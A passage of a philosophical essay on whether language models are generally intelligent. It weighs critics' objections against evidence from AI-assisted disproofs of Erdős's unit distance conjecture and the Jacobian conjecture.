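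Chen and colleagues answer the objection that models lack agency by imagining the Oracle of Delphi as something that answers accurately but only when asked. They think it would be intelligent even though it never acts on its own initiative. Will Conner, a reader of Daily Nous, found this argument hasty. He suggests that general intelligence requires carrying knowledge into new areas, forming new goals when a situation changes, and adapting in pursuit of them. The oracle example does little to refute this, but all three requirements are abilities, so a model's behaviour could disprove the claim that models lack them.

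Chen and colleagues are less convincing when they call requiring a body "anthropocentric bias". They point out that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. But another reader, Daniel Story, noticed that their definition is also anthropocentric, since it requires almost everything a human can do, and some human tasks involve movement. The alien might be intelligent and still not meet the definition. *Nature*'s headline question has a similar problem. *Turing cycles* (2026), a short blog post, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag of abilities" and concludes that the answer is yes in one sense and no in another.

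### Whether we know too much about models

The reply closest to the type-error argument is a letter to *Nature*, *AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026). Vannacci argues that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as black boxes and judge both by their output. He thinks only the human mind is one. We don't fully understand how it works and have no other explanation of what people say, so we are entitled to attribute it to their intelligence. But people designed language models and know that they work by statistical optimisation of token prediction. He thinks this already explains what the models do, leaving nothing for intelligence to explain.

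Vannacci doesn't claim that artificial general intelligence is impossible. He would accept it given evidence that a system's cognitive behaviour "cannot be fully accounted for by its known generative mechanism alone". In a longer Italian version, *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, he adds that nobody has provided such evidence, though it isn't impossible in principle.

On one reading, no model could pass this test, because everything a computer outputs follows from its program, weights and input, however clever the output is. The same standard could also rule out human intelligence. If neuroscientists one day traced every step from a question to a mathematician's answer, this would explain how her intelligence works but wouldn't show that she lacked it.

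If the "known mechanism" is instead just the training objective, it explains too little. Developers know that they rewarded a network for predicting the next token, but not what the network learned in order to do it. The taxi networks all had the same objective, but only one developed a good map of Manhattan. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, says in Johnson's article that "we do not understand why we were successful". Similarly, we know that natural selection favoured brains that helped their owners to reproduce, but this doesn't tell us how anyone does algebra.

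Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, makes a better case for treating people and machines differently. In the comments on Daily Nous, he agrees that we infer intelligence by looking for the best explanation, but insists that we must use everything we know. A glance is usually enough to tell that fruit in a shop grew on a plant, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had spent years making convincing fakes. Developers have trained models to produce text like ours, so such text is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a model.

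Maudlin's point is sound, but it weakens some evidence more than other evidence. Training on human text easily explains why a model sounds thoughtful. It would be a much weaker explanation if the model solved a problem that everyone who wrote that text had failed to solve.

Maudlin says that output alone could never persuade him that a machine is intelligent, because a large enough table of stored replies could pass any typed test, and only the people who filled it in would be intelligent. With 50,000 possible tokens, though, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of 100 tokens, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin replies that the table's size is irrelevant to a conceptual point. He is right, because the example shows that good answers don't logically guarantee intelligence. But an inference to the best explanation doesn't require a guarantee, and we can rule out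 a table that couldn't exist. The table also needs an intelligent person to have worked out each answer beforehand, so it can't explain a model's correct answer to a question nobody had worked out.

In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also object that the same behaviour can come from different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs with people in them, even ones they haven't seen before, but this doesn't show that they can reason flexibly about anything else. In one study, people and language models often agreed when rating news sources, but people withheld judgment when the evidence was thin or contradictory, while the models tended to remain confident.

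This is good evidence that the models were judging differently, and perhaps badly. But the researchers found it by testing the models' behaviour in cases where a careful judge would hesitate, so their objection supports better tests rather than the view that tests are irrelevant. They also list things that models lack, including persistent goals, reliability in new situations and long-horizon reasoning, but a later model could acquire all of these.

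### The unit distance conjecture

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also responded to the mathematical evidence. Models had by then solved several problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, but the researchers argued that these solutions mostly recombined existing techniques and that some of the problems were unsolved only because few people had tried them. In May 2026, a model solved an Erdős problem that a great many people had tried to solve.

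In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. A shrunken grid does better. In a grid with a spacing of 1, each point far from the edge has twelve others at a distance of exactly 5, such as the one three steps across and four up. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns these into unit distances, which makes about 6*n* pairs. With the best choice of scale, Erdős could get about

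*n*^(1 + *C* / log log *n*)

pairs, where *C* is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, and he conjectured that this would happen with any arrangement. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that one of its models had proved him wrong. For infinitely many values of *n*, there are arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is fixed and greater than zero. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin has shown that δ can be 0.014.

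Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version of the proof, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Treat the points of the grid as numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1.
2. Replace these with a richer number system, in which each number has a position in *f* different planes at once. Choose a system with many numbers that lie at a distance of exactly 1 from the centre in every plane.
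3. Collect the numbers that lie within a fixed distance of the centre in every plane, and draw them in one plane only. Adding one of the special numbers from step 2 moves a point by exactly one unit.
4. Let *f* grow. The drawing has at most *A*^*f* points and roughly *B*^*f* unit distances or more, where *B* is larger than *A*.

The exponent is then log *B* / log *A*, which stays above 1 however many points there are. If *A* were 100 and *B* were 110, the exponent would be about 1.02.

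The surprising move is to let *f* grow. Sawin explains that the most natural generalisation of Erdős's grid, which takes more and more points from one richer number system, gives exactly Erdős's old bound. Nothing suggests that a different system would help, let alone an endless sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman had thought of letting *f* grow while looking for a counterexample himself, but considered it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

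The human role in this result is fairly clear. OpenAI's staff chose a collection of Erdős problems and gave them to a general-purpose model, which produced the proof in one attempt. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), one person ran the model, two others checked the proof, and no human is listed as an author. People then used OpenAI's coding tool to improve the exposition. The outside mathematicians checked the argument, shortened it and connected it to earlier work. Sawin's version, for instance, needs only one prime number, while the model's used many.

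The result could be explained as recombination, because the ingredients already existed. Number theorists had built suitable sequences of number systems decades earlier, and others had used similar methods to find the special numbers. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the mathematicians who checked the proof, thinks that a group with the right expertise would have found a counterexample with similar effort. But nobody had a reason to assemble that group, since nearly everyone thought Erdős was right.

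Timothy Gowers suggests a way to measure how much was missing. Imagine the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct a proof. If the hints take *k* bits and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly

2^*k* + *t*

because someone without the hints might have to try all 2^*k* possibilities. "Look for a counterexample" takes only one bit, though Gowers would count it as more because it was so unexpected. He suspects that the whole series for this proof is fairly short, and shorter than for the best human work on a related problem. If so, the model is better at some styles of mathematics than others.

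On this measure, recombination is a matter of degree. Ten bits of hints correspond to about a thousand combinations to try, and 40 bits to about a trillion. Mathematicians also recombine existing ideas in their proofs, and we admire them for picking the right combination. Gowers doubts that we will find a mathematical ability that people have and AI lacks in principle. He expects any remaining difference to be one of efficiency, which would count against an argument that requires a difference in kind.

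The model's written reasoning is some evidence of how it searched. Arul Shankar reports that the model went quickly through a wide range of ideas, mostly looking for counterexamples, and worked methodically once it reached the crucial idea. That doesn't look like blind trial and error, though written reasoning may be an incomplete record of what a model computes. Wood adds a fair warning that a published success doesn't show how often models have produced proofs that were wrong.

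### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a point (*x*, *y*, *z*) and computes another point using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volumes around each point. If the determinant is never zero, two points that are close enough together can't land on the same spot. The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, implied that no two points could land on the same spot under such a map, however far apart they were.

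In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a counterexample that he had found using Claude Fable 5, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. It fits in three lines:

- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. At the second point, for example, the last line gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also verified the map with a proof-checking program.

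Terence Tao thinks brute force was very unlikely to find the counterexample. In his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), he points out that the determinant of such a map could have about 1,300 terms that vary from point to point, all of which must cancel. That is far more conditions than the map has coefficients to adjust.

Tao then makes the example less surprising. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. The cubic (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) arises in three ways, because any of its three factors could have been the linear one, so different starting points can give the same result. But if we know that the linear factor was *t* − 1 and all the factors change very slightly, we can still tell which root came from the linear factor, because it is the one near 1. Multiplication can therefore give the same result for distant starting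 points while giving different results for nearby ones, which is what a counterexample needs. The remaining step is to choose a version of this map whose starting points form ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao shows that one choice works, but says he has no fully satisfying geometric reason why.

The division of labour is harder to establish here. The announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map, but it is unclear how much guidance Alpöge gave. People supplied most of the later understanding. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) reports that others found an infinite family of examples and a geometric explanation within days. Gao extended the construction to every higher dimension, with help from Claude Fable 5 on the proofs. The conjecture is still open in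 two dimensions.

Existing texts explain this result even less well than the previous one. A couple of days after the announcement, the mathematician John D. Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. Claude answered that his premise was wrong, since nobody had found a counterexample (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026). A summary of the existing literature would have included the same claim. The map was not in that literature, and rearranging its sentences would not have made those terms cancel.

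The best remaining comparison for defenders of the type-error argument is with natural selection, which produced the eye without understanding optics. Perhaps a trained model finds proofs in the same blind way. But natural selection had to build and test enormous numbers of bodies, while OpenAI's model rejected bad ideas before finishing them, as a person does. We know too little about the search behind the Jacobian result to say the same of it with confidence. Training itself may well be blind, but a blind process can produce something that understands, as natural selection did when it produced people who understand optics.

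### Uneven abilities

These two results don't show that models are good at everything. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, writing before either result, contrast high benchmark scores with performance at work. They cite 2023 analyses that found the best systems of the time could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job. Newer models may do better. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that models are sensitive to how a prompt is worded and depend on people to set their tasks and correct their mistakes.

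In medical research from 2025 that they cite, models stayed accurate even when key information was missing, but became unstable when conditions changed slightly, and gave fluent but flawed reasoning. Their accuracy without key information is as worrying as their instability. We would be suspicious of a doctor who made the right diagnosis without seeing the scan, because she was probably relying on something other than the evidence.

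People often call this mix of strengths and weaknesses jagged intelligence, because a graph of a model's abilities would have peaks and valleys. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that soon after ChatGPT appeared, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski asked what the nature of these systems' intelligence is, if it isn't human. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel give one answer in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They expect AI to combine superhuman insight with errors that few people would make, sometimes within a single subject. They also deny that general intelligence is a single quantity that could be used to rank every system.

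If they are right, critics can't infer from a silly mistake that a model lacks intelligence. Nor can enthusiasts infer from a great proof that it would make a good research assistant. With people, one ability is a fairly good guide to others. Someone who can disprove an Erdős conjecture can probably also tell which finding in a report matters most. Inferring one ability from another is unreliable with models, so Chen and colleagues need evidence from each kind of task, and a mathematical discovery is little evidence that a model could do a typical job.

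However, uneven abilities don't support the type-error argument, because something that is the wrong kind of thing to be intelligent couldn't be foolish either.

### From an answer to a mind

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever draw a much stronger conclusion from behaviour in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They argue that systems like ChatGPT have understanding, beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions, and they leave consciousness aside. They don't start from a theory of mind or from how the network calculates. They start from ordinary descriptions, such as that ChatGPT answered a question or suggested a restaurant, and then add connections that most people accept:

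1. ChatGPT answers questions, often correctly and on a huge range of subjects.
2. Something that reliably answers questions knows things.
3. What knows something also believes it.
4. Answering is an action, and actions involve intentions, which in turn involve wanting something.

No single connection has to hold without exception, because the case rests on how well the whole set fits. Cappelen and Dever also reject the reply that a model is "just" a predictor of tokens, because a true low-level description doesn't rule out a higher-level one, just as being a collection of cells doesn't rule out being a person.

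The weakest part of Cappelen and Dever's argument is its starting point, that ChatGPT answers questions. A defender of the type-error argument can say that it does so only in the sense that a pocket calculator does, or a recorded voice that gives the time. Cappelen and Dever think that we mean such descriptions literally, but people also mean it more or less literally when they say that a thermostat responds to the cold, and they don't conclude that it has desires. The word "answer" is therefore not enough to support the argument. The range of ChatGPT's answers is better evidence, because answers given at different times and on different subjects have to be consistent with each other, which isn't required of a thermostat's responses. Their case therefore depends on how coherent a model's behaviour is, and a model that changes its answer when someone rewords the question is a problem for them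 as well as for Chen and colleagues.

To defeat step 3, critics need only show that behaviour can be evidence that a model understands something, even if it never shows that the model has desires.

### What would change a critic's mind

A reader of Feser's post asked which behaviour requires intelligence and will therefore always be beyond computers. Another reader replied on Feser's behalf that no behaviour matters, however impressive. Feser denies that his view and that of Chen and colleagues are rival explanations of the same evidence. He compares AI to stage magic. However convincing Penn and Teller's tricks become, we know they aren't real magic, because they use sleight of hand and illusion. He thinks the way AI works makes it equally clear that it only simulates intelligence.

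Other critics say what would change their minds, or at least where to look for evidence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues want reliable performance in new situations. Maudlin would give more credit to a silicon-based alien, because it would presumably have evolved somewhat as we did. Fenoglio requires a position in a human practice, which institutions might one day grant, though no behaviour can secure it. Only Feser's view comes close to ruling out every kind of evidence.

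Refusing to name evidence that would disprove a claim isn't a fault in itself. Nobody can say what observation would show that the number two is green, but we are still sure it isn't.

But a critic who takes this position also has to give up failed tests as evidence against understanding. Feser writes that programs can often be "tripped up" in ways that reveal a lack of understanding, but that passing would only show a better simulation. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model understands a subject, and that it would pass a certain test 90 per cent of the time if it did and 30 per cent of the time if it didn't. Failing would lower the chance to under 2 per cent, and passing would raise it to 25 per cent. Whatever the exact numbers, if failing a test would count against understanding, passing it has to count in favour, if only slightly.

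A conceptual claim also needs an argument, even though it doesn't need an experiment. Feser's comparison with magic works because we know that real magic would have to use something other than ordinary physical means, but we don't know this about intelligence. He takes from Searle the argument that programs respond to the physical properties of symbols and not to their meanings. But brain cells also respond only to the physical and chemical properties of signals. One could reply that human thought involves more than brain cells, as many people believe. That is a substantial theory about human beings, though, and defenders of the type-error argument who don't hold it lack Feser's grounds for confidence.

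The type-error argument rests on two claims, that maps aren't intelligent and that a trained model is only a map. A defender may reasonably refuse to let any achievement count against the first claim, but the second is about particular machines, so the argument can't be purely conceptual. When one of these machines produces a correct proof that was in none of the texts it learned from, that is a reason to doubt that it is only a map, and the defender can't dismiss the result by pointing out that maps don't prove theorems.
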